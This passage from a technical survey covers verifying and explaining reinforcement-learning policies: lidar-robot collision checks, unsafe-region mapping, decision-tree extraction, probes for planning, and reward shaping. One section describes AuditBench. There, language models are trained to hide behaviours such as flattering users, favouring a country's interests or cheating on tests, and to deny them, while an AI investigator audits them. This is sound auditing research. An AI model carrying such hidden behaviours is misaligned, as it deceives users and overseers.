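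The researchers checked six properties of each policy, for a total of 4,680 queries. Three properties concerned moving forward when an obstacle was dangerously close, either straight ahead or 30° to one side, while the robot had room to turn. The other three concerned endlessly alternating right and left turns, and turning in full circles in each direction. The researchers used the Marabou verifier with a limit of 12 hours per query. Single-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes and twelve-step queries a few hours. The 9.6% of queries that ran out of time were all twelve-step queries, which left about 450 of the 1,560 queries about full circles unresolved.

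The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, for which the verifier found a violation. For full circles, it also gives the number of queries the verifier decided.

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision on the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision on the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
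| Full circles to the left | 56 of 133 | 5 of 190 | 26 of 224 |
| Full circles to the right | 56 of 117 | 120 of 217 | 30 of 228 |

Of the 780 policies, 752 could make at least one kind of collision, and 778 broke at least one of the six properties. The two that satisfied all six were both trained with PPO. To choose between them, the researchers searched for the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which each policy would still move forward. The distance was slightly over 0.42 m for one policy and 0.88 m for the other. The more cautious policy would tend to take longer routes and might fail to reach a target close to an obstacle.

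Comparing the five versions from each seed also showed that further training could undo good behaviour. In 21 cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO, a policy satisfied a full-circle property and a later version broke it. A check therefore applies only to the exact weights checked, not to later versions from the same training run.

For comparison, the researchers also searched for collisions with a gradient attack, which repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most raises the score of the bad action. The verifier had found 2,126 violations of the three collision properties, and the attack found about two-thirds of them (1,421). Each attack started only from the centre of the allowed ranges and took 40 steps, so a more thorough search would probably have found more. But even that search couldn't have shown that the other 214 collision properties held.

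The researchers also tried flawed policies on a physical Turtlebot and saw the predicted collisions and loops. This shows that the violations weren't just quirks of the encoding. They don't report the number of trials, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

### What a counterexample implies

All the policies in the study succeeded at least 96% of the time, yet 96% of them could collide. The first figure is a share of runs, while the second is the share of policies with at least one input that leads to a collision. A policy that drives into an obstacle for one rare combination of readings therefore counts as a violator, just like one that does so constantly. The Reinforce and PPO policies chose actions at random according to learned probabilities during training, but the researchers made them deterministic for the check. If engineers deployed the random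 versions, a counterexample would show that a collision might happen, with a probability that the query doesn't calculate.

The robot may also never meet the counterexample. Amir and colleagues allow every combination of readings within the stated ranges because the robot has no map and, they argue, could encounter any arrangement of obstacles. Some combinations are ordinary. If the robot faces a flat wall 18 cm away, the neighbouring beams read about 21 cm, and all seven readings fall within the ranges for a collision straight ahead. Other combinations, with readings that jump between 20 cm and 1 m from one beam to the next, need several narrow objects around the robot. These might occur among chair legs but are unlikely in an empty corridor.

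The policy's own behaviour also affects which readings the robot encounters. If the policy always turns away at half a metre, the robot may never get within 18 cm of a wall, and a bad decision at that distance would do no harm until a person stepped in front of it. The case for admitting all readings is strongest if nobody knows where the robot will work. If it will stay in one building, engineers can use the counterexample to set up a test there and see whether the robot ever gets into that position.

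To count only clear violations, the researchers required the bad action's score to exceed every other action's by a margin. They set this margin at the 75th percentile of the gap between the best and second-best scores in ordinary runs, and divided it among the steps in queries about loops. A "holds" answer therefore means that the policy never chooses the bad action by more than that margin. The count of 752 is a minimum, and the two policies that passed may still break a rule narrowly.

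The six properties also don't cover every danger. At a distance of 20 cm, neighbouring lidar beams are about 10 cm apart, so the robot could hit a thin chair leg that stands between them and doesn't affect any reading. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that engineers have to write such properties by hand as ranges of inputs, and that earlier work on training with them used only three to five. Their program writes properties during training instead. Whenever the agent does something unsafe, the program forbids that action for a small range of inputs around the preceding observation, and it merges similar ranges. Engineers then don't have to foresee each danger, but the program can only learn from accidents that happen in training.

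### How large the unsafe region is

A check can also measure the share of the input ranges in which the policy breaks the rule. Corsi and colleagues did this for robots that were learning to navigate. Late in training, the safe share of the input ranges fell while the success rate stayed high, because the networks had learned shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles. The researchers stress that the measured share is not the probability of a violation in use, since it gives every input the same weight. For example, a policy that breaks the rule in 1% of the input ranges could spend half its time in that 1%.

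Engineers who want to repair a policy also need to know where the unsafe inputs are. Mapping them all exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic formula, when even finding one may be difficult. Researchers have therefore developed approximate methods. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) introduced ε-ProVe, and *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method, RF-ProVe.

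RF-ProVe runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and fits many small decision trees to the results. The trees cut the input space into boxes, and the program picks out those in which every sample led to the target action. If a box contains too few samples, the program draws fresh ones inside it and discards the box if any of them leads to a different action. The number of samples comes from the same calculation as the ceiling after a clean test record. For at most 0.5% error with 99.9% confidence, $n$ must satisfy

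$$0.995^n \le 0.001, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.995} \approx 1{,}378.1$$

so each box needs 1,379 samples. The samples really are independent, because the program draws them itself. The confidence level applies to each box separately, however, so a search through thousands of candidates could let a few bad boxes through. The fresh samples matter a great deal. Without them, the error in a simulated moon-landing task was 3.5% instead of 0.3%.

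The comparison below includes VCAS, a smaller set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and Dubins rejoin, a simulated task in which one aircraft joins another in formation. "Coverage" is the share of the true region's volume that the map includes, which the researchers estimated from 10,000 samples. "Error" is the share of the map that lies outside that region. The target coverage was 90% in both tasks.

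| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

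The exact method couldn't handle networks as large as the one for Dubins rejoin. PREMAP proves that everything on its map belongs there, but it was slow and missed the target on the harder task. RF-ProVe wasn't always the fastest. On the moon-landing task, RF-ProVe took 59 seconds and ε-ProVe took 12, though RF-ProVe needed only 42 regions and ε-ProVe needed 440.

The target in these tests was a particular action, such as pushing a cart to the left, rather than a violation. The methods would work the same way for an unsafe action, but which kind of mistake matters depends on how engineers use the map. If they use it to decide where a run-time shield should switch on, the 10% of the unsafe region that the map leaves out is the danger. If they use it to show where the policy is known to act safely, those gaps are harmless and the 0.3% error is the problem.

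### From single decisions to whole runs

All the maps above concern single decisions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call checks of single decisions step-wise and describe them as the most mature part of the field. Engineers can run these checks with ordinary network verifiers and without a model of the environment. In the survey's comparison on reinforcement learning policies, tools based on bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew, which agrees with the results of the 2026 competition.

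A multi-step check tests whether any run from a given set of starting states can reach an unsafe state. The verifier needs a model of how the environment responds to actions. It calculates which actions the policy might take in the starting set, uses the model to work out the set of possible next states, and repeats this for every step. Each set has to be slightly too large to guarantee that it contains every state the agent could reach, and the excess accumulates. If each step made the set 10% too wide, it would be more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps and would probably overlap with unsafe states that the agent can't reach. Splitting the starting set into smaller parts reduces the excess, but the verifier must then repeat the calculation for each part. If the requirement is a temporal-logic formula, the verifier must also track how much of the formula the run has fulfilled, which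 can enlarge the problem exponentially.

Sometimes a single-step check is enough to prove safety for runs of any length. Engineers look for a set of safe states from which the policy's action always leads to a state in the same set. An agent that starts in the set then never leaves it, so it stays safe. Checking this requires looking at most one step ahead, so an ordinary verifier can do it. The 2026 competition included 12 queries of this kind, on control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The hard part is finding a suitable set, and engineers often use a second neural network to do it. The proof also depends on the model of the environment. If the real robot slips on a wet floor and the model doesn't include slipping, the robot may leave the set.

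The survey lists the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification as an open problem. Without them, it is hard to compare multi-step methods in the way the annual competition compares verifiers for single decisions.

### Memory, teams and transformers

The Turtlebot's policy depends only on its current readings. Many agents that see only part of their surroundings have recurrent networks instead, which carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next as a kind of memory. The same observation can then lead to different actions depending on what came before. A verifier has to check whether any hidden state the agent could reach would lead to an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues explain in their survey that nobody has a good way to describe the reachable hidden states. If the verifier includes states the agent can't reach, it reports counterexamples that no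 history could produce. If it follows every history step by step, the number of cases quickly becomes unmanageable.

The number of joint situations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Engineers can check each agent separately, but this may miss failures that no agent causes alone. For example, two delivery robots might each correctly judge a doorway to be free and then collide in it. The survey does not establish when separate checks are enough to ensure a team's safety. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses both agents with memory and teams of agents, with probabilistic guarantees instead of full proofs.

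In transformers, the networks behind language models, fixing which units are on or off does not make the network linear, because the attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and applies a smooth function called softmax. Verifiers can bound these operations, but keeping the bounds tight is harder. One of the 2026 competition's benchmarks used image-recognising transformers with only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, which their designers had kept small to make verification feasible. The queries allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range.

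Language-model agents are hard to verify because of their size and because their inputs are hard to specify. Engineers can describe "an obstacle less than 185 mm ahead" as a range of numbers, but there is no such range for "any request to free up disk space". Another benchmark in the competition uses a partial workaround. A language model converts different wordings of a sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot, into points in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier then checks that a small network with 128 hidden units correctly classifies every point in a box around them. The proof covers only the small network, not the language model that determines whether a new wording falls inside the box.

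## Studies of reading and explaining a policy

A verifier's counterexample shows engineers that the Turtlebot will drive into an obstacle for one set of readings, but not why. The network might ignore one of the lidar beams, or it might have learned a rule that works almost everywhere and fails here. The reason matters because it suggests where else the robot will fail and how to repair it.

Explanation methods try to show why an agent acts as it does. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or a whole policy. The methods below mark the inputs that influenced an action, copy the network into a form that people can read, or look for plans in the network's activations (the numbers its units output as it runs). An explanation can be convincing but wrong, so the most useful studies test explanations.

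### Marking the inputs that mattered

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influence the agent's choice. To make one for a video game, researchers can blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again and record how much the action scores change. Repeating this for every patch produces a heat map. Other methods calculate how sensitive the scores are to each pixel, or mask whole objects. For the Turtlebot, an engineer could change each lidar reading by 1 cm and record the effect on the score for "forward". The result would apply only near that set of readings, because very different readings activate different hidden units.

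People then use the map to form a hypothesis about what the agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested three such hypotheses in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They used versions of Atari games whose state they could edit, so they could move an object and see whether the map changed as the hypothesis predicted.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. The map for one agent lit up at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright when the wall moves sideways. Instead, it became fainter when the researchers moved the wall left and brighter when they moved it right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together also changed the pattern. The highlight depended on where the tunnel was, so it didn't support a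 general claim about tunnels.

The other explanations came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the agent's own position, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. The researchers reset the displayed number at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. But the saliency map looked much the same each time, and changes in brightness were only weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). Enemies also seemed to become brighter as they approached the player, but the brightness hardly changed when the researchers moved them closer or farther away.

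These experiments show that an explanation based on a saliency map needs its own test, but they covered only two games and one training algorithm, so they don't show that the maps usually mislead. Researchers rarely carried out such tests. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only three of those claims had further experimental support. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses. Their survey dates from 2019, and practice may have improved since.

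### Searching around one decision

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) changes meaningful variables, such as the position of a taxi in a small grid game where it collects a passenger, rather than blurring part of the screen, which can produce an image that the game would never show. The program starts from one state, changes one variable by one step and runs the policy on the result. It repeats this from each new state where the action stays the same and goes no further where the action changes. This gives the complete connected region of states in which the policy chooses the same action, along with the smallest changes that lead to a different one.

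When a fully trained taxi policy was about to pick up its passenger, the region contained three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should. When the same policy was driving south towards a passenger, the region contained 125 states. A half-trained policy drove the wrong way from that position, and its region contained only the starting state.

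A small region is therefore right for a pickup but a sign of confusion on the road, so a person still has to judge whether the boundary is sensible. The answers are exact because the program queries the policy itself, but the method needs discrete states, and large regions take many queries. Elashkin and Grumberg did not test whether the method makes it easier for people to find faults.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

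A decision tree is a sequence of simple questions, such as "Is the central reading below 0.2?", with an action at the end of each branch. Saulières lists 34 works that copy an opaque policy into a readable one, and half of them use decision trees. Another 54 works train a policy that is readable from the start.

The best-known copying method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced. It needs the trained network and two estimates of return. $V(s)$ is the expected return if the network acts from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and the network acts after that. The algorithm works as follows:

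1. Let the network control the agent for several runs, and record each state together with the network's action.
2. Draw training examples from all the records so far, favouring states where a wrong action costs most.
3. Fit a decision tree to these examples with a standard algorithm.
4. Let the new tree control the agent for several runs. Record the states it reaches, but label each one with the action that the network would take there.
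5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, and keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 matters because the tree's mistakes take the agent to states that the network never visits. Records of the network's own runs therefore don't show how to recover.

In step 2, the chance of drawing a state is proportional to

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the loss from taking the worst action there. Suppose the Turtlebot is in open space, and its three actions have expected returns of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. The weight is 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. Close to a wall, the returns might be 0.85 and 0.80 for the turns and −1 for moving forward, which gives a weight of 1.85. VIPER would draw the second state about 90 times as often. The tree can then spend its questions on telling walls from open space, and it doesn't have to copy choices that hardly matter.

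The theory behind this is an exact equation. If $\hat\pi$ is the tree and $s_0, s_1, \dots$ are the states that it visits in a run of $T$ steps, then

$$V(s_0) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(V(s_t) - Q(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

The left side is the return lost by replacing the network with the tree. The right side adds up the loss from the tree's choice at each step, which is at most the weight $\tilde{\ell}(s_t)$. (In full, $V$ and $Q$ also depend on the number of steps left.) Bastani and colleagues use this to bound the loss for a more general version of their algorithm. The bound doesn't apply to decision trees, because no known way of training them meets its assumptions, so VIPER has no such guarantee. It still worked well in practice, where trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes achieved perfect scores in Pong, in a simplified version of Pong and in cart-pole,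 a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

### What a proof about the tree covers

A decision tree divides the possible states into regions with one action each, which makes it much easier to verify than a neural network. In the simplified Pong, a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle at the bottom. Bastani and colleagues wrote the ball's movement and the tree's choices as linear inequalities, then used a solver to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from each new position, so the tree never loses.

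The tree had played perfectly, but the solver found a starting state from which the ball got past the paddle. The researchers fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, so the safety proof applies only to this easier game. For cart-pole, they described a check that covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

None of these proofs applies to the original network. Even if a tree chooses the same action as the network in 99.9% of the states in a set of test runs, the network could still break the rule in the other 0.1%, or in states that the runs never reached. To extend the proof to the network, engineers would have to show that both choose the same action in every relevant state, which requires verifying the network itself. Deploying the tree instead of the network is simpler. This can reduce performance, but it did not in these three tasks.

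A tree that is easy to verify can still be hard to read. A tree of 999 nodes with two answers per question ends in 500 branches, so a person could follow one decision but would struggle to survey them all. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for this, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are larger than they need to be for their performance. The questions also have to be about meaningful quantities, because a tree of questions about individual pixels would be hard to interpret at any size. In Pong, instead of the screen image, the tree received quantities that describe the state of the game. Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable for safety-critical systems and point out that most verification needs a model of the environment in such terms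 anyway.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers can also look for meaning in the network's activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Planning ahead helps because one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, but the agent had no built-in model of the game to plan with. Its network has a memory and runs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

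The researchers guessed that a planning agent would track, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these values from the agent's activations. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations at the square in question, so they had only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by themselves. These probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board.

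When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the agent first formed a short route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. Paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several developed at once.

A probe might pick up information that is present in the network but has no effect on the agent's actions. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues altered the activations that represented the plan, and they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a plan they had chosen. This is stronger evidence than an untested saliency map, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed with it.

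The method depends on guessing the right concepts in advance, which is easier in a puzzle made of squares than in a language model. The decoded plans also contained errors, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a path. Engineers could use probes like these to spot a violation before it happens, but they would first have to measure how many planned violations the probes miss.

### How well explanations help people find faults

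*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a test of whether explanations help non-experts find a fault. The researchers trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship sideways and shoots at approaching aliens. They hid the ship from one agent, so it could not see its own position. It needed extra training but reached almost the same average score as the normal agent.

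Sixty people watched a video of each of two agents and said which one was faulty. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and answered again. Each explanation showed a moment from the game next to an altered version in which the agent would have acted differently, with the differences highlighted. For half of the participants, a neural network generated the altered image by changing the original as little as possible. The other half saw the most similar image from 25 million recorded game frames.

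| Participants who | Generated images: before | after | Real images: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picked the faulty agent | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| also named the fault | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

The faulty agent's ship never moved in the generated images, which strongly suggested that the ship's position didn't affect the agent's choices. The real images often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, and some participants said they found them confusing. The drop from 63% to 47% could be chance, but the real images clearly didn't produce the same improvement. Both groups had the same amount of practice, so practice alone can't explain the success of the generated images.

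All 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including those who did worse after seeing them, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an explanation works.

The task was easier than a real audit. Participants knew that one of the two agents had a fault, and they chose its cause from four options. An engineer usually has one agent and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. The study didn't measure how often people would see a fault in a sound agent. With 30 people per group, the true success rate for generated images could be from about 73% to 98%.

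Other studies have had mixed results. In one described by Rachum and colleagues, people who could query an agent's behaviour interactively at first had fewer correct ideas about it than people who watched a fixed set of highlights. The interactive group overtook the highlights group only after several rounds of checking.

### Comparisons with a baseline

Engineers can often learn a lot by running an agent and looking at its answers, so an explanation tool is worth using only if it adds to what they learn this way. Two benchmarks from 2026 measured how much such tools add by planting a known behaviour in language models and having an AI investigator look for it with and without each tool. Neither benchmark used agents trained by reinforcement learning on a task, but the tools are similar to those above.

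In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the ten facts in the question. Some models also learned to explain their decisions correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. The investigator saw a model's answers to ten questions and had to predict its answers to others. The table shows how often the investigator was right.

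| Extra information | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

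Gradients measure how strongly each fact influences the decision, much like a saliency map, and RelP refines the same idea. These two were the only internal tools that consistently helped. Three others did not reliably beat the baseline: the logit lens, which converts mid-network activations into words; a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many labelled features; and circuit tracing, which follows influences from one feature to another.

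Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on the fact itself, regardless of what the model did with it. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the investigator and gained only one or two percentage points over RelP.

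Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open-ended task in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 versions of a much larger model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained it not to admit this. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

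With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a second language model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text. Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on models with stronger training against confession. One tool meant to make the models more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the models then confessed to faults they didn't have.

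Some tools found useful evidence that the investigator failed to use. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". It may shrink with better investigators, since the one used, Claude Haiku 4.5, is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The sparse autoencoder did help with one model that was biased against AI regulation, raising the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, although two tools that used only prompts reached 15.

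Given these results, engineers should compare the benefit of any explanation tool with that of spending the same effort on ordinary questions and tests. Looking inside a network may still be useful.

### From a suspected fault to a check

If a saliency map shows that the left lidar beam has almost no influence on the Turtlebot near a wall, engineers have good reason to check for collisions on the left. The check may find nothing, for instance because the robot always turns in that situation. A strong influence from the left beam doesn't show that the robot turns away at every distance where it should, and assuming that it does is the more dangerous mistake. Evidence that a requirement holds has to come from a procedure that would, at least probably, have found a violation in a stated set of situations.

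*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) combines the two kinds of work in a tool that connects explanation methods to a model checker, so that engineers can see how a change to a policy affects the exact probability of a violation. Gross applied it to a policy for ordering platelets, a blood product that keeps for only about five days. A blood bank may run out if it orders too few, and has to throw some away if it orders too many. The policy chooses how much to order based on the day of the week, the stock at each age and any pending order.

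The full model of the blood bank has 1,684,220 states. For the main check, COOL-MC explored only the 5,209 that the trained policy can reach. The probability of running out within 200 steps was 2.9%. Each day takes two steps, one for the order and one for the demand, so this covers 100 days. The policy would meet a requirement that this probability stay below 5%. But Gross found that the best possible policy for the full model has a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, so a policy can meet the requirement and still be far from the best.

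The model checker also showed that in about half of the cases where stock ran out, it had never fallen below five units beforehand, so a manager who waited for a low-stock warning would have had no time to react.

To find out which inputs the policy relies on, Gross disconnected them one at a time and recalculated the probability of running out of stock. Without the figure for the freshest stock, it rose more than elevenfold, to about 33%. Without the pending order, it didn't change. Disconnecting an input has the same effect as fixing its value at zero, so this increase may be partly due to the policy responding badly to a false value, as well as to the loss of the true figure.

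Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. This changed the action in 11.8% of the reachable states, but the chance of running out stayed at about 2.9%. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when stock is already plentiful. Another possibility is that those states rarely occur, so they may account for far fewer than 11.8% of days. Engineers can use the recalculated probability without knowing which explanation is right, because it is exact for the modified policy. The probability does depend on the model, which uses demand figures from one Dutch region and limits daily demand to 20 units.

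### Scoring explanations by repairs

The benchmark of faulty agents that Rachum and colleagues propose, called EvalXRL, would judge explanations by whether they help someone repair an agent. It is still a design without results. An AI coding agent would receive a broken agent, its source code and one explanation method, and could use the method as often as its budget allowed. It would then submit a repaired agent, which would receive the score

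$$\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here $P$ is performance on the task after the repair, before it, and for an agent that never had the fault. If the broken agent earns 40 points, the sound one 100 and the repaired one 85, the score is 45/60 = 0.75. A coding agent without any explanation method would attempt the same repair. If it scored 0.60, the method would get credit for only the remaining 0.15. Another coding agent would receive a plain description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the fault and how much in fixing it.

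The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. With the lower factor, a reward ten steps away counts for about six millionths of its value, so the agent favors small rewards that come soon. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for some fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They plan at least six attempts for each combination of fault and method.

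They also acknowledge that an explanation that helps a language model might not help a person, and that planted faults may differ from those in deployed systems. A repaired agent could score 1 on the performance measure and still break a rule it leaves out.

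## Theorems about adding a requirement to the reward

If the reward leaves out a rule, engineers can try adding a penalty for breaking it. Theorems about rewards show which policy is best after such a change. They hold for any training algorithm, but they don't show whether training will find the best policy. Most also assume a Markov decision process with finitely many states.

### Why potential-based bonuses cancel

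Extra rewards can easily backfire. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of places with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and there is no discounting. If engineers add a bonus of 3 for every step to the right, a step right gives 2 and a step left gives −1. A step right and back then gives 1, so an agent that repeats it forever collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If engineers also subtract 3 for every step to the left, the round trip gives −2, as it did without the bonus.

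Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. Engineers give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the following reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

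When the added rewards are summed, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last terms remain. The last term is zero if the run ends, because engineers set the potential of any ending state to zero. If the run never ends, the last term shrinks to zero with $\gamma^T$. The total is therefore $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

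The same argument works from any later state. As Klassen shows, the value $Q(s,a)$ of every action in state $s$ falls by exactly $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

### Two routes to a goal

This guarantee is useful if the best policy already follows the rule and shaping is only needed to speed up learning, but it also means that shaping can't correct a best policy that breaks the rule.

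Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. A shortcut takes two steps and passes through a forbidden cell, while a detour takes four steps and avoids it. The first step's reward is not discounted, so the best policy takes the shortcut, which returns $0.9^1 = 0.9$, over the detour, which returns $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

An engineer might give the forbidden cell a potential of −100 and every other cell a potential of zero. When the robot enters the cell, it receives $0.9 \times (-100) - 0 = -90$. When it leaves one step later, it receives $0.9 \times 0 - (-100) = 100$, which discounting reduces to 90. The two rewards cancel, as they would for any other potential.

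A plain penalty, which the robot doesn't get back, can change the outcome:

| Reward | Shortcut | Detour | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.9 | 0.729 | Shortcut |
| Potential of −100 on the forbidden cell | 0.9 | 0.729 | Shortcut |
| Penalty of 0.1 on entry | 0.8 | 0.729 | Shortcut |
| Penalty of 0.2 on entry | 0.7 | 0.729 | Detour |

The robot enters the cell on its first step, so the penalty $p$ is not discounted. The detour is better when $0.9 - p < 0.729$, which means $p > 0.171$.

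### Why the right penalty is hard to find

The threshold of 0.171 is the difference between the best return with a violation and the best return without one. Engineers need to know both returns to calculate it, but in a large problem they use training because they can't work out the best policy on their own.

The threshold also varies from place to place. If the detour took 20 steps, it would return only 0.135, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.765. Chance can raise the threshold much further. Suppose the shortcut runs beside the forbidden cell and the robot slips into that cell with probability 1%, without losing any time. The expected penalty is then $0.01p$, so $p$ must exceed 17.1 before the original detour becomes the better route.

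For a small environment that engineers know completely, a computer can find a suitable reward if one exists. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe an algorithm that takes a model of the environment and a set of acceptable policies. It returns a reward under which those policies are the best, or reports that none exists. They tested it on a small grid with a goal and a fire, in which the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious beside the fire. With the calculated reward, the agent quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy slightly different from both.

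The algorithm needs an exact description of the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that even if a suitable reward exists for each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Engineers who tune a penalty in one building therefore can't assume it will work in another.

A huge penalty may look like the safe choice, but it can make learning harder. Suppose an untrained robot picks one of the two original routes at random whenever it sets off. Its expected return is

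$$0.5(0.9 - p) + 0.5 \times 0.729 = 0.8145 - 0.5p$$

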